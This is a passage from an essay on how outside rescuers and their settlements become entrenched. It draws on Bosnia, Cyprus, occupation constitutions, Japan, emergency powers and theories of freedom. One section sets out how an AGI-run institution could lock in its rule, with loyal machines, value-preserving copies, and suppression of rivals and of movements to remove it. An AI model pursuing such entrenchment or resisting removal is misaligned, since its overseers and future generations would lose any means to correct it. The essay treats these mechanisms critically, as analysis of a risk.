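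The High Representative's powers may also have made local compromise less likely. *Baghdad, Tokyo, Kabul* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2008) argues that foreign enforcement weakens local enforcement. Citizens who expect an outsider to punish violations have little reason to risk doing so themselves, and over time they lose the habit. The paper's example is Cuba, whose 1902 constitution gave the United States a right to intervene if Cuba's democratic institutions failed. Cuban factions refused to compromise, and each tried to draw the United States in on its own side. Something similar may have happened in Bosnia, where a politician can reject an unpopular compromise and leave the High Representative to impose it. But it is hard to show that the parties would have compromised without him, since they were already deadlocked when he acquired the powers.

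The office is proving difficult to end. Christian Schmidt, the High Representative since 2021, announced his resignation in May 2026. The council's Steering Board failed to agree on a successor in June and again on 14 July. Radio Slobodna Evropa's *Vijeće za provođenje mira u BiH i dalje bez dogovora* counted the July meeting as the board's third on the question. An American diplomat, Louis Crishock, took over on an acting basis. In early December he said he would carry out the full mandate until the board reached a consensus, according to N1's *Acting High Representative Louis Crishock urges Bosnia's leaders to tackle reforms*. The Bonn powers were therefore still in force, although nobody had agreed to renew them.

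Hardly any of the governments involved wants the Office of the High Representative (OHR) in Bosnia and its powers to last forever. In July, Dnevnik.ba's *Europa i Amerika žele zatvaranje OHR-a* (2026) reported that the EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, and the United States both wanted the office closed. The governments disagree about when to close it and on what terms. *KRAJ OHR "SVIRA" I AMERIKA*, in the Serbian daily Novosti, reported that at the UN Security Council in late October, Russia demanded closure without conditions and China warned against making the powers permanent, while the EU, Britain and France defended the post and its authority.

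Since 2008 the council has made closure depend on a list of conditions known as "5+2", one of which is resolving who owns state property. Marjanović's *Ko će staviti tačku na međunarodni nadzor nad BiH?* quotes Milan Petković, a lawyer who doubts that the office will close on those terms because he sees no sign that the parties will settle the property question as the council requires. Petković wants the office gone, and the outlet, a broadcaster in Republika Srpska, is not neutral. But the difficulty is real, because the office will close once the inhabitants cooperate, and they live under a settlement that rewards them for not cooperating. One way around this is an expiry date. Klix.ba's *Britanski lord predlaže kako zatvoriti OHR* (2026) reports a British peer's proposal for a last High Representative with one task and a clear deadline.

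### Cyprus and the unamendable articles

Bosnia's constitution can be amended in principle, but the one Cyprus adopted at independence from Britain in 1960 barred any amendment to its "basic articles". Greek Cypriots were about four-fifths of the population, and many of them wanted union with Greece. Turkish Cypriots were just under a fifth. Greece, Turkey and Britain had largely worked out the settlement in Zurich and London the year before. It reserved the presidency for a Greek Cypriot and the vice-presidency for a Turkish Cypriot, and each could veto decisions on foreign affairs, defence and security. Tax laws needed separate majorities among the representatives of each community. Most of these arrangements were among the basic articles that Article 182 made permanent.

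A separate Treaty of Guarantee made Greece, Turkey and Britain outside guarantors of the settlement. If someone breached the treaty, the three were to consult one another. If they could not act together, each reserved the right to act alone, with the sole aim of restoring the state of affairs the treaty had created.

The settlement broke down within four years. In November 1963 President Makarios proposed thirteen constitutional changes, including the removal of both vetoes. Article 182 ruled out several of them. Turkey rejected the proposals, and fighting broke out in December. Turkish Cypriots left the government, though accounts differ on whether they did so by choice or under duress. In 1964 the Supreme Court allowed the remaining government to depart from the constitution on grounds of necessity. In July 1974 the military regime in Greece backed a coup against Makarios. Turkey then invaded,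 citing its right under the treaty, and the island is still divided.

The unamendable articles did not keep the institutions in place for long, but they left a government that wanted to change those institutions with no lawful way to do so, even if the other side agreed. The guarantee gave each outside power a legal argument for using force. If a rule that nobody can amend becomes intolerable, people are likely to break it, and they may break much else at the same time.

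### How long occupation constitutions last

These two cases might suggest that outsiders' constitutions generally outlive their purpose. The broader evidence shows that most of them die young.

Elkins and colleagues began with about 1,600 militarised disputes between states since 1816, read case histories to find the ones that involved an occupation, and added the recent occupations of Afghanistan and Iraq. They counted 107 occupations in 59 countries. They then used their own chronology of national constitutions to identify every new constitution adopted during an occupation or within three years of its end. Only 26 of the occupations produced any, for a total of 42 constitutions. The Soviet Union or Russia was the main occupier in fourteen cases, the United States in nine and France in eight.

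Elkins and colleagues measured each constitution's life as the time until someone suspended or formally replaced it. They used a survival model, a statistical method that allows for constitutions still in force when the study ends. The published version, *Constitution Making in Occupied States* (2008), put the life expectancy of an occupation constitution at about 13 years, compared with 17 for constitutions in general. Half of the few that outlasted the occupation were gone within two years. A follow-up by the same researchers, *Military Occupations and their Constitutional Residue* (2008), left out the years under occupation, and life expectancy fell to 5 years.

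Their explanation is that a constitution lasts if it is *self-enforcing*, meaning that every party strong enough to overturn it prefers to keep it. Some parties may lose under it, but they must expect to do worse if they gamble on a new bargain. An occupier can keep a constitution in place even if it is not self-enforcing, but it then tends to fall once the occupier leaves.

The averages are weaker evidence against lock-in than they appear, because some occupation constitutions had short lives only because the occupier kept replacing them. Afghanistan had four under Soviet occupation between 1979 and 1987, but this turnover doesn't show that Afghans were free to choose. A constitution could last much longer when the occupier was content with it. Poland's 1952 constitution lasted 40 years, 37 of them under what the study counts as Soviet occupation.

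In the follow-up, Elkins and colleagues compared constitutions on 112 topics and found that a new constitution typically matches its predecessor on about 81 per cent of them. This suggests that much of a country's constitutional design can outlive the text, although the figure measures only which topics both documents cover or omit, not what they say about them.

The sample also has limits. It includes constitutions that no occupier imposed, such as France's 1946 constitution, which counts because it came within three years of the German occupation. It leaves out colonies, partial occupations and missions under UN authority, and it does not include Bosnia or Cyprus. With only 42 constitutions, a few long-lived ones can shift the average considerably.

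### Japan as the exception

Japan's constitution is one of the long-lived cases. General Douglas MacArthur's staff drafted it in about a week in February 1946, and it took effect in May 1947. Article 9 renounces war and forbids Japan to maintain armed forces. Japan Today's *Path to amendment uncertain 80 years after promulgation of Japan Constitution* (2026) reported in November 2026 that the country had still never amended it.

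The constitution was less American than this history suggests. Japanese negotiators secured a second chamber of parliament and removed an article that would have made the state the ultimate owner of all land. Elkins and colleagues compared the constitution's list of rights with those of 63 constitutions then or previously in force. Japan's 1889 constitution was the closest match, and the American one ranked sixth.

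They attribute the survival of Japan's postwar constitution mainly to the bargain it contained. Conservatives disliked Article 9, but the constitution let them keep the emperor, though without power. The left wanted Article 9 to prevent a return to militarism. The Socialists regularly won enough seats to block an amendment to Article 9 but never enough to abolish the monarchy. Citizens sometimes enforced the constitution themselves. In 1960 Prime Minister Kishi pushed a revised security treaty with the United States through parliament while the opposition was absent, and mass protests followed. The treaty survived, but Kishi resigned.

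By 2008 Japan's Socialists had all but collapsed. Elkins and colleagues concluded that the balance had broken down and that an amendment was likely within a few years. Eighteen years later no amendment has passed, so something other than the Socialists' veto must also be keeping the constitution in place. Their follow-up suggests that the American promise to defend Japan may have contributed by making it easier to do without a conventional army.

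An amendment needs two-thirds of each house of parliament and then a majority in a referendum. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi wants a proposal in sight by February 2027, when her Liberal Democratic Party holds its convention. Her coalition has two-thirds of the lower house but lacks even a majority in the upper house, and its two parties disagree about Article 9. The Liberal Democrats would keep the present wording and add a clause recognising the Self-Defense Forces, Japan's military since 1954, while the Japan Innovation Party would delete the ban on armed forces.

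### Endorsed persistence and blocked change

Outsiders shaped the constitutions of both Japan and Bosnia, and later governments in both countries have tried and failed to revise them. The two cases may still differ, because lock-in depends on whether people could change an institution, not on its age. An institution can last because people keep choosing it (*endorsed persistence*) or because they cannot change it (*blocked change*).

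Whether people approve of an institution and whether they could change it are separate questions, so there are four possibilities:

| | People could change it | People could not change it |
|---|---|---|
| **Most people want to keep it** | Endorsed persistence | Lock-in that nobody has noticed yet |
| **Most people want to replace it** | Change is likely | Blocked change |

The top right-hand cell is the easiest to overlook. A population that is happy with its guardian gives no sign of whether it could dismiss him, and may not know. Opinion polls therefore cannot settle whether an institution is locked in. The results of past attempts to change it are more informative.

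Japan belongs mostly in the top left-hand cell. From 2016 to 2019, parties open to amendment held two-thirds of both houses, but they could not agree on a text and never put one to the voters. *Rethinking Japan's Constitution for a New Era* (Sakaiya, 2026) notes that voters broadly support building up Japan's defences but do not share the ruling party's view that Article 9 needs amending. *Japan's ruling LDP push to accelerate constitutional revision debate draws opposition* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that about 14,000 people rallied outside parliament to defend the constitution on its anniversary in November 2026.

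On the other side, a Liberal Democratic lawmaker in the same article calls it "extremely abnormal" that the Japanese people have never had a chance to decide on revision. He has a point, since a third of either house can keep the question from reaching the voters. But at the next election, Japanese voters can replace most of the people who would have to agree.

Bosnia is closer to blocked change, although "most people" is hard to define there. Bosniaks are about half the population, Serbs a little under a third and Croats about 15 per cent. If a simple majority could rewrite the constitution, the largest group might come close to doing so alone, and the smaller groups might then be unable to change the new rules. So removing the vetoes would not necessarily leave the future more open for everyone.

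The exclusion of Sejdić and Finci is a clearer case, because opening those offices to all citizens does not have to deprive any of the three peoples of a share in power. The parties have kept the exclusion in place by tying it to their larger dispute.

### From states to a protector with no rival

Most occupation constitutions ended during the occupation or very near its end, so the figures on them show little about how long an arrangement lasts when a protector whom nobody can challenge stays and wants to keep it. Occupiers also tend to leave, often because their voters tire of the expense or another power forces them out, but neither has to happen to the protector in the running example. If it stays, the Polish constitution's 37 years under Soviet power are a better guide than the average of 5 years without an occupier. If it chooses to leave, its institutions will have to survive without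 it, as MacArthur's did, and they probably won't unless the main local parties prefer them to the alternatives.

The commitment problem carries over better, because it depends on who holds the vetoes, not on how many outside powers there are. If the protector persuades the civilisation's states to give up the weapon by granting each a veto over a new world council, they will have the same reasons as Bosnia's parties to keep their vetoes once the danger has passed.

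A protector without rivals would be better placed to repair such a mistake. In Bosnia and Cyprus, outside powers backed different sides, which made compromise harder and, in Cyprus, led to an invasion. A sole protector could revise the council as soon as it saw the council failing. But a civilisation under a single protector would have nobody outside to turn to for help except that protector. In Bosnia, Sejdić and Finci could take their complaint to a court outside the country, and the European Union could offer the parties something in exchange for reform.

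These cases also cover too little time to show what a settlement would do over a thousand years. Japan's constitution, the oldest of the three still in full operation, is less than a century old. In ordinary history, shocks eventually break even rigid institutions. Poland got rid of its constitution after Soviet control collapsed, and the Cypriot settlement broke down in civil violence. Such shocks can be terrible, and a protector exists to prevent the worst of them. If it prevents them all and provides no peaceful way to change the institutions it has built, they could last much longer than any that historians have studied.

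## The protector's lasting power

A rescue can entrench the rescuer as well as a society's institutions. In the running example, the protector has a good reason to stay as long as anyone could still build the weapon. That reason may never expire, so a protector with a narrow task and no wish to rule could end up ruling permanently.

### How a temporary power becomes permanent

If the weapon needs no scarce ingredient, the protector cannot end the danger with a single intervention and then leave. Instead, it announces a standing restriction and sends inspectors to look for anyone assembling a device.

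Unlike a war or an epidemic, this danger has no natural end, and a good record does not show when it is safe to stop looking for it. A century without an explosion would be likely if the inspections were working, but also if nobody wanted to build the device any more. The surest way to find out is to stop inspecting, but that would risk the explosion the protector exists to prevent.

To catch one would-be bomber in a million, the inspectors may need to know what everyone buys, whom they meet and what they say in private. Encryption would not protect anyone in the surveillance system Bostrom describes, because people would wear cameras that showed whatever they typed. The same footage would reveal who was organising a strike or a movement to expel the inspectors. Even a protector with no interest in politics would have a sincere reason to stop that movement, because its success would let people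 build the weapon again.

The protector has no rival to correct it, and the restriction gives it a reason to prevent one from emerging. A state strong enough to expel the inspectors could also shelter bomb-makers, so the protector has to keep every state too weak to expel inspectors.

The protector has to judge for itself whether the danger has passed. It holds the evidence and may have to keep some of it secret, because describing foiled plots would help future plotters. Even a fair-minded protector would lean towards staying. If it left too early, cities could be destroyed and everyone would know it was at fault, but nobody could prove that it had stayed fifty years too long.

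The protector's successors will eventually inherit a working surveillance system and a population that cannot resist it. The inhabitants may have had good reason to trust the original protector, but they did not choose its descendants or the later versions of its software.

The protector's rule could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should, but this is not inevitable. A cheap shield against the device would give the protector a clear point at which to leave. But learning how to stop the device probably requires learning how it works, so the protector may have banned the research that would produce a shield.

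### How the three interventions differ

A one-off intervention is the least likely to give the protector lasting power. Once the protector has destroyed the essential ingredient, it needs no network of informers and no staff whose jobs depend on the danger. But it has shown that it can reach anywhere on the planet, and it could come back. It also has to be sure that it destroyed everything. If chemists could make the ingredient from something common, someone must watch them, and the intervention becomes a standing restriction. The protector may not know when it intervenes whether this will be necessary.

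How far a standing restriction drifts depends on the weapon it covers. Bostrom notes that how feasible it is to police such a device depends on how long it takes to deploy, how visible the preparations are, and whether they look different from lawful activity. The same facts determine how much the inspectors learn about people's politics. If every half-built device gave off a signal that a satellite could detect, the protector would not need to listen to anyone's conversations, but if the preparations looked like cooking, it would need to watch every kitchen.

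Bostrom thinks his surveillance system would plausibly save money even if it never prevented a catastrophe, because it would make ordinary policing much cheaper. People who had grown used to streets without crime would have a reason to keep the cameras unrelated to the weapon.

A guardian already has the power that the inspectors might gradually acquire. Before it can leave, it needs to know whether a civilisation is fit to govern itself. This is a vaguer question than whether people can still build one device, which is what inspectors need to know, and there is no agreed standard for answering it. The longer the guardian governs, the less practice the inhabitants have at governing themselves, and the more reasonable its doubts become.

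### Bostrom's warnings and his reply

Bostrom acknowledges many of these dangers. Better methods of social control could protect despots from rebellion. They could also let an intolerant majority impose its views on people who can no longer hide. People who know they are being recorded may become cautious and conventional. A world government would create what he calls a "single point of failure", since one takeover would capture everything. The subjects of a bad regime today can look across the border and see that other people live differently, which they could not do under a world government.

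Bostrom also considers building the surveillance system in advance and leaving it mostly unused. He quotes a warning about this from the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagines compulsory cameras in every home that officials switch on only with a warrant. The officials might obey the law scrupulously for many years, but the system would be hard to take down, and someone could later misuse it out of malice, panic or misplaced confidence. Building such a system, which Bostrom calls "turnkey totalitarianism", is therefore risky even if the builders never intend to misuse it.

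Bostrom replies that a vulnerability might give only hours or days of warning, whereas a reliable system would take years to build. If a crisis came first, frightened governments might rush to build a cruder system, with fewer safeguards and worse motives. A careful project started in calm conditions might therefore lower the risk of tyranny by making the rushed one unnecessary. He adds that the protection might be worth even some increase in that risk.

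This reply depends partly on how likely a crisis is, as some invented figures show. Suppose a careful project has a 5 per cent chance of ending in tyranny, and a crash programme built in response to a crisis has a 40 per cent chance. If a crisis is 20 per cent likely, waiting carries an 8 per cent risk (0.2 × 0.4), so building early is safer. If a crisis is only 10 per cent likely, the risk of waiting falls to 4 per cent, and building early is more dangerous. The 5 per cent must also allow for a crisis that comes after the careful project is finished, when frightened people would have a complete surveillance system ready to use. Bostrom suggests dividing control of the system among several parties, but he leaves open how well that would work in practice.

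The reply supports preparing early more than it supports the protector in the running example, which arrives after the weapon is public and the calm is over.

### What emergency powers have done in practice

Romans tried to limit emergency power with a deadline. In the early and middle Republic, a consul could name a *dictator*, usually at the Senate's request, for a particular task such as fighting a war or holding an election. The dictator had to leave office within six months, or earlier if he finished the task, as was expected of him. In the traditional story, Cincinnatus won his war in 458 BC and returned to his farm about two weeks later. Romans used the office dozens of times over three centuries, and it did not turn into a monarchy.

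Other people helped hold the dictator to his deadline. He did not declare the emergency or appoint himself, the other magistrates stayed in their posts, and the soldiers were citizens who expected to go home. The office fell out of use after 202 BC. When Sulla revived it in 82 BC, he had just won a civil war with an army loyal to him, and the law that made him dictator set no time limit. He had many of his opponents killed, rewrote the constitution to strengthen the Senate, and then resigned.

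Sulla's resignation shows that a ruler nobody can remove may still leave. But he had also shown what a general could do with the title of dictator. Caesar became dictator for ten years in 46 BC and for life in early 44, and senators murdered him within weeks. Mark Antony soon passed a law abolishing the dictatorship, but this achieved little because generals still commanded the force that had backed the office. Within two years he, Lepidus and Octavian held much the same powers under another name. Octavian, later known as Augustus, refused the title of dictator and ruled until he died.

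Modern constitutions also contain emergency powers. In *When Democracy has a Fever*, Lührmann and Rooney (2019) studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that democracies were 59 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. Erosion here means a decline in the features that make a regime democratic. The increase is relative, so if 2 in 100 democracies eroded in an ordinary year, about 3 in 100 would erode in a year of emergency rule, and most would not.

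Lührmann and Rooney (2020) explain in *Autocratization by Decree* that emergency powers suit a leader who wants to weaken democracy because they let him bypass its constraints while appearing to respect the constitution. But a state of emergency can be a symptom of democratic decline as well as a cause. A leader who is already undermining the courts is more likely to declare one, and the wars and crises that prompt such declarations can harm democracy by themselves. So the 59 per cent figure probably does not measure what the emergency powers caused, and it does not count any disasters they averted.

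The Israel Democracy Institute's *Summary* of a comparative study of South Korea, India, Hungary, Venezuela and Turkey also reports a clear link between states of emergency and faster democratic decline. But the outcomes varied with whether parliament, the courts or voters could still overrule the leader. In Turkey, the government declared an emergency after a failed coup in 2016 and kept it in force for two years, during which voters narrowly approved a much stronger presidency. India's emergency of 1975 to 1977 ended after Indira Gandhi called an election and lost it. In South Korea, President Yoon declared martial law in December 2024, members of parliament got past soldiers to vote it down within hours, and the Constitutional Court removed him the following April. A parliament or court could constrain a protector without rivals only if the protector chose to obey it.

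*Terrorism and Democratic Recession*, a law review essay, considers how terrorism could damage a democracy through emergency powers, the growth of a repressive state apparatus, and a populist politics hostile to opposition. It tentatively puts most weight on the last two. If that is right, a protector that repealed its emergency decrees but kept its cameras and staff would have given up the less important part of its power.

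### The charge against research on existential risk

Some critics think the study of existential catastrophe makes all this more likely. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that greater fear makes extreme measures easier to justify, and that no fear is greater than that of extinction. They describe a "Stomp Reflex", in which governments respond to a disaster by asserting their authority. They say disaster research finds that panic among elites is real, while mass panic, which officials tend to expect, is a myth. They also cite a study of natural disasters in which death tolls were higher where the executive used more emergency provisions, even after allowing for the disaster's severity.

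Cremer and Kemp's main precedent is nuclear weapons, a technology that could destroy civilisation. In response to the threat of sudden war, the United States gave its president sole authority to launch the arsenal and built an unprecedented system of official secrecy. The critic Elaine Scarry calls the result a "thermonuclear monarchy". Cremer and Kemp argue that these changes made the country less democratic without necessarily making it safer.

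They criticize a whole approach to the subject, which they call techno-utopian. It weighs present losses against an astronomically valuable future, and they fear that this comparison could make almost any act look justified. They single out Bostrom for his surveillance scheme and for an earlier paper in which he defended preventive intervention, arguing that states might sometimes have to violate another state's sovereignty to stop it from developing a technology that could end all life.

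Cremer and Kemp go too far in calling surveillance Bostrom's "preferred solution", since he says that he offers no judgement on the overall balance. But they are mainly worried about misuse, which does not require his endorsement. Bostrom writes in his abstract that a general defence against certain inventions would need worldwide surveillance, and an ambitious official could easily quote that and leave out the conditions. Still, Cremer and Kemp do not show that any government has used this literature in that way. Their historical examples involve leaders who exploited attacks and weapons that everyone already knew about, and such leaders may not need philosophers' arguments.

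They would prefer to ban dangerous technologies before anyone develops them, and to let citizens decide which risks to take. They point to the 1976 convention against hostile uses of weather modification, which seems to have curtailed research. Such a ban could have prevented the crisis in the running example. Once the instructions are public, though, someone has to enforce the ban, and the enforcer can become entrenched like any other protector.

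They also expect voters to restrain extreme measures, because voters know that they could be the victims. But Bostrom thinks that after a few great cities had been destroyed, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If he is right, the inhabitants may freely invite the protector in, but their consent would not give them or their children a way to make it leave.

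### When the usual ends of power no longer apply

Rulers who wanted to stay forever have so far always failed. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that this may not be a good guide to the future. They assume *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. With it, they think, people could build institutions that faithfully pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years. They go through the things that have brought down states in the past and ask which of them would remain:

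- Foreign powers. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years and ended in military defeat. Outsiders can also unsettle a regime by example, as when members of the Soviet party saw that people elsewhere were richer and happier. Under a world government, there would be no outsiders.
- Ageing and death. New leaders may want different things from the old ones. AI systems need not age, and copies could survive an accident or an assassination. It is unclear how much this matters, since one analysis they cite suggests that without ageing the average dictator would have ruled only about four years longer.
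- New technology. The printing press helped Protestantism to spread, and farming favoured hierarchy. Such upheavals would stop once people had invented everything important. They might stop sooner if one group were so far ahead that no invention could help the others overtake it.
- Rebellion. A coup needs soldiers and officials to join in or stand aside. Machines that were loyal to the regime would do neither.

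The institution would also have to keep its own purposes from changing. It could store its goals in an artificial mind that had studied them closely, and keep copies of that mind in many places, protected by the methods computers use to detect and repair errors in data. If something unexpected came up, it could start an untouched copy of the original mind and ask it what to do. It could also ask many copies the same question in different forms and follow the majority. If certain ideas kept changing the copies' minds, the institution could avoid those ideas altogether.

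Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a dominant institution could secure itself against outsiders just by stopping them from building weapons of mass destruction, building a rival of similar strength, and leaving to settle other parts of space. A protector enforcing a standing restriction already has to do the first two, so an institution that could last for millions of years might look much like a weapons inspectorate to the people living under it.

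The argument has demanding conditions. The builders must first solve the *alignment problem*, which is how to make an AI system reliably pursue the goals they intend. Finnveden and colleagues say nobody has yet done so. The institution must also start with unchallenged military and economic power, for instance because most of the world's powers agreed to set it up. The protector in the running example has that power by assumption, but it meets the other conditions only if it is, or controls, an advanced and reliable AI system.

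Finnveden and colleagues argue that such an institution is feasible, but they do not claim that anyone will build one. They are more confident that it could preserve information or defeat its rivals than that it could eliminate every source of drift, and they accept that an alien civilisation might end it. They also do not think that all long-lasting institutions are bad. For example, an institution could protect its inhabitants' ability to change their minds by being stable against everything except a democratic vote.

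The list of past causes of collapse is not meant to be complete, and this is probably the weakest point in applying the argument to history. Even if each familiar cause could disappear, an unfamiliar one might take its place. But a protector's subjects could hardly rely on an unknown weakness to free them.

In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), William MacAskill argues that power can become permanent even if it is not secure at the start. A government confident of lasting 10 years may use them to secure the next 20, and use those to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The process could therefore become irreversible long before the technology for permanent rule exists, while a well-meaning protector still sincerely describes its powers as temporary.

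The essay also suggests why a government might begin. Rapid progress in AI could bring cheap biological weapons and other sudden dangers. Widespread surveillance would help contain them, and the same surveillance would protect those in power. MacAskill is more willing than Finnveden and colleagues to say how likely this is. He thinks extensive control over the future is fairly likely to become possible this century, and that some people will probably try to use it. That forecast rests on further assumptions, including an AI-driven explosion of technological progress, so it is less secure than the narrower claim about feasibility.

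### Whether good intentions are enough

The discussion so far has assumed that the protector means well. A permanent protector can fail in three ways, and only one of them involves bad intentions. A defender of guardianship could say that good intentions remove most of the worry, since the frightening cases above involve people like Caesar, but a well-meaning protector can still fail in the other two ways.

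The protector may become corrupt if its values change or if someone worse inherits or seizes its power, and nobody could then reverse the corruption. If its power is permanent, even a small annual risk of corruption can become large over time. A constant risk of 0.1 per cent a year amounts to about 10 per cent over a century and 63 per cent over a thousand years. If the risk instead starts at 10 per cent in the first century and halves in each later century, the total never exceeds about 19 per cent. Methods like those Finnveden and colleagues describe for preventing drift in values would reduce the risk, if they worked.

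The protector may also be sincerely mistaken. It might wrongly decide that a branch of physics is too dangerous to study. It would then have no reason to hide the decision or feel guilty about it, and it might patiently explain its reasoning to anyone who complained. Forethought notes that moral progress often depends on open debate, in which people have to answer their opponents, and that a dictator need never hear an opposing view. Stability makes this failure worse, because a machine that checks every new thought against its original values and discards any that conflict would be well protected against corruption but unable to discover that those values were wrong.

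The protector may also stay good, make no serious mistakes and still be impossible to remove. People disagree about whether anything has gone wrong in that case, because they disagree about what freedom requires.

In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as the absence of *domination*, which is subjection to a power that could interfere at will, whether or not it does. A slave whose kindly master lets him do as he likes is still unfree. On this view, making the protector kinder would not make the people it protects free, because they would still be living by its permission. They would need control over it. Pettit later gave the example of someone who hands a friend the key to the drinks cupboard and tells the friend to return it only on a day's notice. The friend interferes by keeping the key when the owner asks for it sooner, but does not dominate the owner,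 because the owner set the terms.

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reply that freedom depends on how probable interference is. Kramer imagines a giant, stronger and cleverer than all his neighbours, who could rule them but does not want to and goes to live alone in a cave. The giant seems to dominate everyone on Pettit's account, but Kramer finds it odd to say that they are less free because of a power he will almost certainly never use. Any large enough group of citizens could also band together against the rest, so if the mere possibility of interference takes away freedom, perhaps nobody has ever been free.

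Pettit objects that if only probability mattered, a slave could make himself freer by flattering his master. Carter and Kramer answer that people's freedom depends on which combinations of acts are open to them. The flattering slave can speak his mind or keep his privileges, but not both, so he is still much less free than his master.

This answer matters for the protector because, while the giant would leave his neighbours alone whatever they did, the protector would leave the inhabitants alone only until they tried to remove it, and would then almost certainly stop them. They can keep their peaceful lives or try to govern themselves without a protector, but not both. Carter and Kramer can therefore count a loss of freedom even under a perfectly good protector. They would probably think the loss small if few people wanted to try and the protector interfered with nothing else, whereas Pettit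 would see a basic wrong in the relationship. If the protector would leave when asked, Carter and Kramer would have little left to object to, but Pettit would still object unless the inhabitants could force it to leave.

Both sides usually discuss people who are alive at the same time. In *The Freedom of Future People*, Andreas Schmidt (2023) considers people who have not been born yet, and argues that anyone who values freedom should also care about its long-term distribution. He understands freedom as the range and quality of the options people can take, which is closer to Carter and Kramer's view than to Pettit's. He also judges policies by their expected effects, given current evidence. A permanent protector then has to be assessed by how it will probably treat every later generation, and evidence of its good character today is a weaker guide to how it will treat each successive one.

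A German case he cites shows how a duty to future people can restrain a government. In 2021, Germany's Constitutional Court faulted a climate law for leaving too much of the cut in emissions to later years, when people would have to give up far more of their freedom. A guardian could also shift burdens onto later generations. If it tells each generation that the next one will be ready for self-government, the burden of the delay will always fall on people who had no part in accepting it.

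Concern for future freedom is compatible with rescue, since extinct people have no options. But Schmidt distinguishes two reasons for valuing freedom, and in the running example they can conflict. One is to promote freedom, which on his working assumptions includes a reason to create people who will have a great deal of it. This favours almost any rescue that leaves later generations reasonably free. The other is to respect persons, which gives a reason not to create people whose freedom falls below a decent minimum, but no reason to create free people. A guardian that saved the civilisation and then raised its descendants under very tight control would give them grounds for complaint, even though they owed their existence to the rescue.

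## Paths of development that a rescue closes

Even if a guardian left every later generation reasonably free, it could still narrow what the civilisation can become. The inhabitants might never try certain technologies or learn what people learn by governing themselves. They might also no longer make the decisions that shape their history, because someone else would make them.

These losses can occur separately. A protector might give a civilisation every invention it would ever have made, and the inhabitants would still have no practice in settling their own quarrels. If the protector also ran excellent schools, they might become capable citizens, but of a society that someone else had designed. A people that votes to give up a branch of chemistry loses a technology, but does so by its own choice.

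### Technologies never tried

Banning a weapon usually blocks other technologies too. If someone had stopped physicists from studying chain reactions in 1933, there would have been neither atomic bombs nor nuclear reactors, some of which now supply the isotope used in most nuclear-medicine scans. Nobody in 1933 could have identified the loss of those scans, because nobody had discovered the isotope yet.

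A protector's bans are hard to review fairly because reviewers can see the plots it foiled and the devices it seized, but not the cures that people would have invented without the bans. Even an honest review will therefore tend to underestimate the harm the bans do.

Isaac Asimov's novel *The End of Eternity* (1955) imagines this loss for all of humanity. An organisation called Eternity works outside time, revising history for humanity's good by looking for the smallest change that will prevent each disaster. In one case, a technician tampers with a machine so that a student misses a lecture. The student never becomes a solar engineer, an invention is delayed by ten years, and a war in the following century never happens. Many such changes repeatedly erase space travel from history. When humans finally reach the stars, they find other species already there, return home, lose heart and slowly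 die out.

A novel is not evidence, and Asimov stipulates that other species would get there first. But the story shows how well-meant corrections could add up to a loss that nobody chose. If each correction averts a war but cuts humanity's remaining chance of leaving Earth by 1 per cent, each may look worthwhile. After 100 corrections, 37 per cent of the original chance is left, and after 500, less than 1 per cent.

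In the novel, a woman from the far future and one of Eternity's technicians prevent the organisation from ever existing. This also brings the first nuclear explosion forward from the thirtieth century to 1945. Their intervention is also irreversible, and they make it without asking the people of the twentieth century.

### Mill on freedom that outsiders give

The classic argument about lost political learning comes from John Stuart Mill's *A Few Words on Non-Intervention* (1859). Mill asks whether a free country may help another people to overthrow its rulers. If the rulers are native and depend only on native support, his answer is generally no. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

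1. A people stays free only if it is determined to be free, so that no ruler or faction at home can force it to be otherwise.
2. This determination rests on feelings and virtues that tyranny keeps people from developing.
3. People have the best chance of developing them in an "arduous struggle" to free themselves, because they become attached to what they have made sacrifices for.
4. If outsiders win the struggle for them, they receive free institutions without that attachment.
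5. Some general or group of conspirators will then soon destroy the institutions, or keep them as empty forms.

Mill concludes that liberty bestowed by others "will have nothing real, nothing permanent". He considers the objection that people cannot learn the virtues of free people while living in slavery, so they must become free first. He accepts that this would be decisive if intervention really gave people freedom, but he thinks it usually does not.

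The third step is the most doubtful. A struggle can teach solidarity, but it can also put the best-armed faction in charge. Mill admits that countries that won their own freedom have later lost it. He says little about other ways of learning, such as running a town council or a trade union under a government that tolerates them.

Mill allows several exceptions. Outsiders may act in self-defence, or press both sides to settle a civil war that neither can win. They may also help a people whose rulers depend on foreign troops. He thought Britain would have been right to oppose Russia when it sent an army to help Austria defeat a Hungarian revolution in 1849. The Hungarians had already shown that they could probably win if left alone.

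### Walzer and Doyle

The political philosopher Michael Walzer (1977), in *Just and Unjust Wars*, made Mill's argument central to the modern debate but also made it stricter. He reads Mill as claiming that intervention *necessarily* fails to bring freedom, because only the members of a community can win its internal freedom. Mill's own text is more cautious. He writes that intervention can "seldom" be right and declines to say "never".

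Both supporters and opponents of an intervention can use the argument. Walzer recalls in his 2007 commentary on Mill's essay that almost every American leader during the Vietnam War said that Vietnamese freedom depended on the Vietnamese, while opponents of the war made the essay a favourite text.

Walzer's *The Moral Standing of States* (1980) gives a clearer picture of what people learn from a struggle. Nicaragua's Sandinista rebels lost their first campaign against the Somoza government in 1978 and won the following summer. Between the campaigns they negotiated with other opponents of the government, who made them commit to the kind of regime they would create. Walzer thinks that if a foreign army had rescued the rebels in 1978, it would have cut this bargaining short, and the army and its favourite faction would have chosen the new regime. His example shows how bargaining can shape a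 government, but not that the result was worth another season of war.

Walzer permits intervention in three cases: to support a people fighting for independence from a larger state, to counter another power's intervention, and to stop massacre or enslavement. In 1980 he added mass expulsion to the third. He does not require victims of a massacre to prove themselves in a struggle first.

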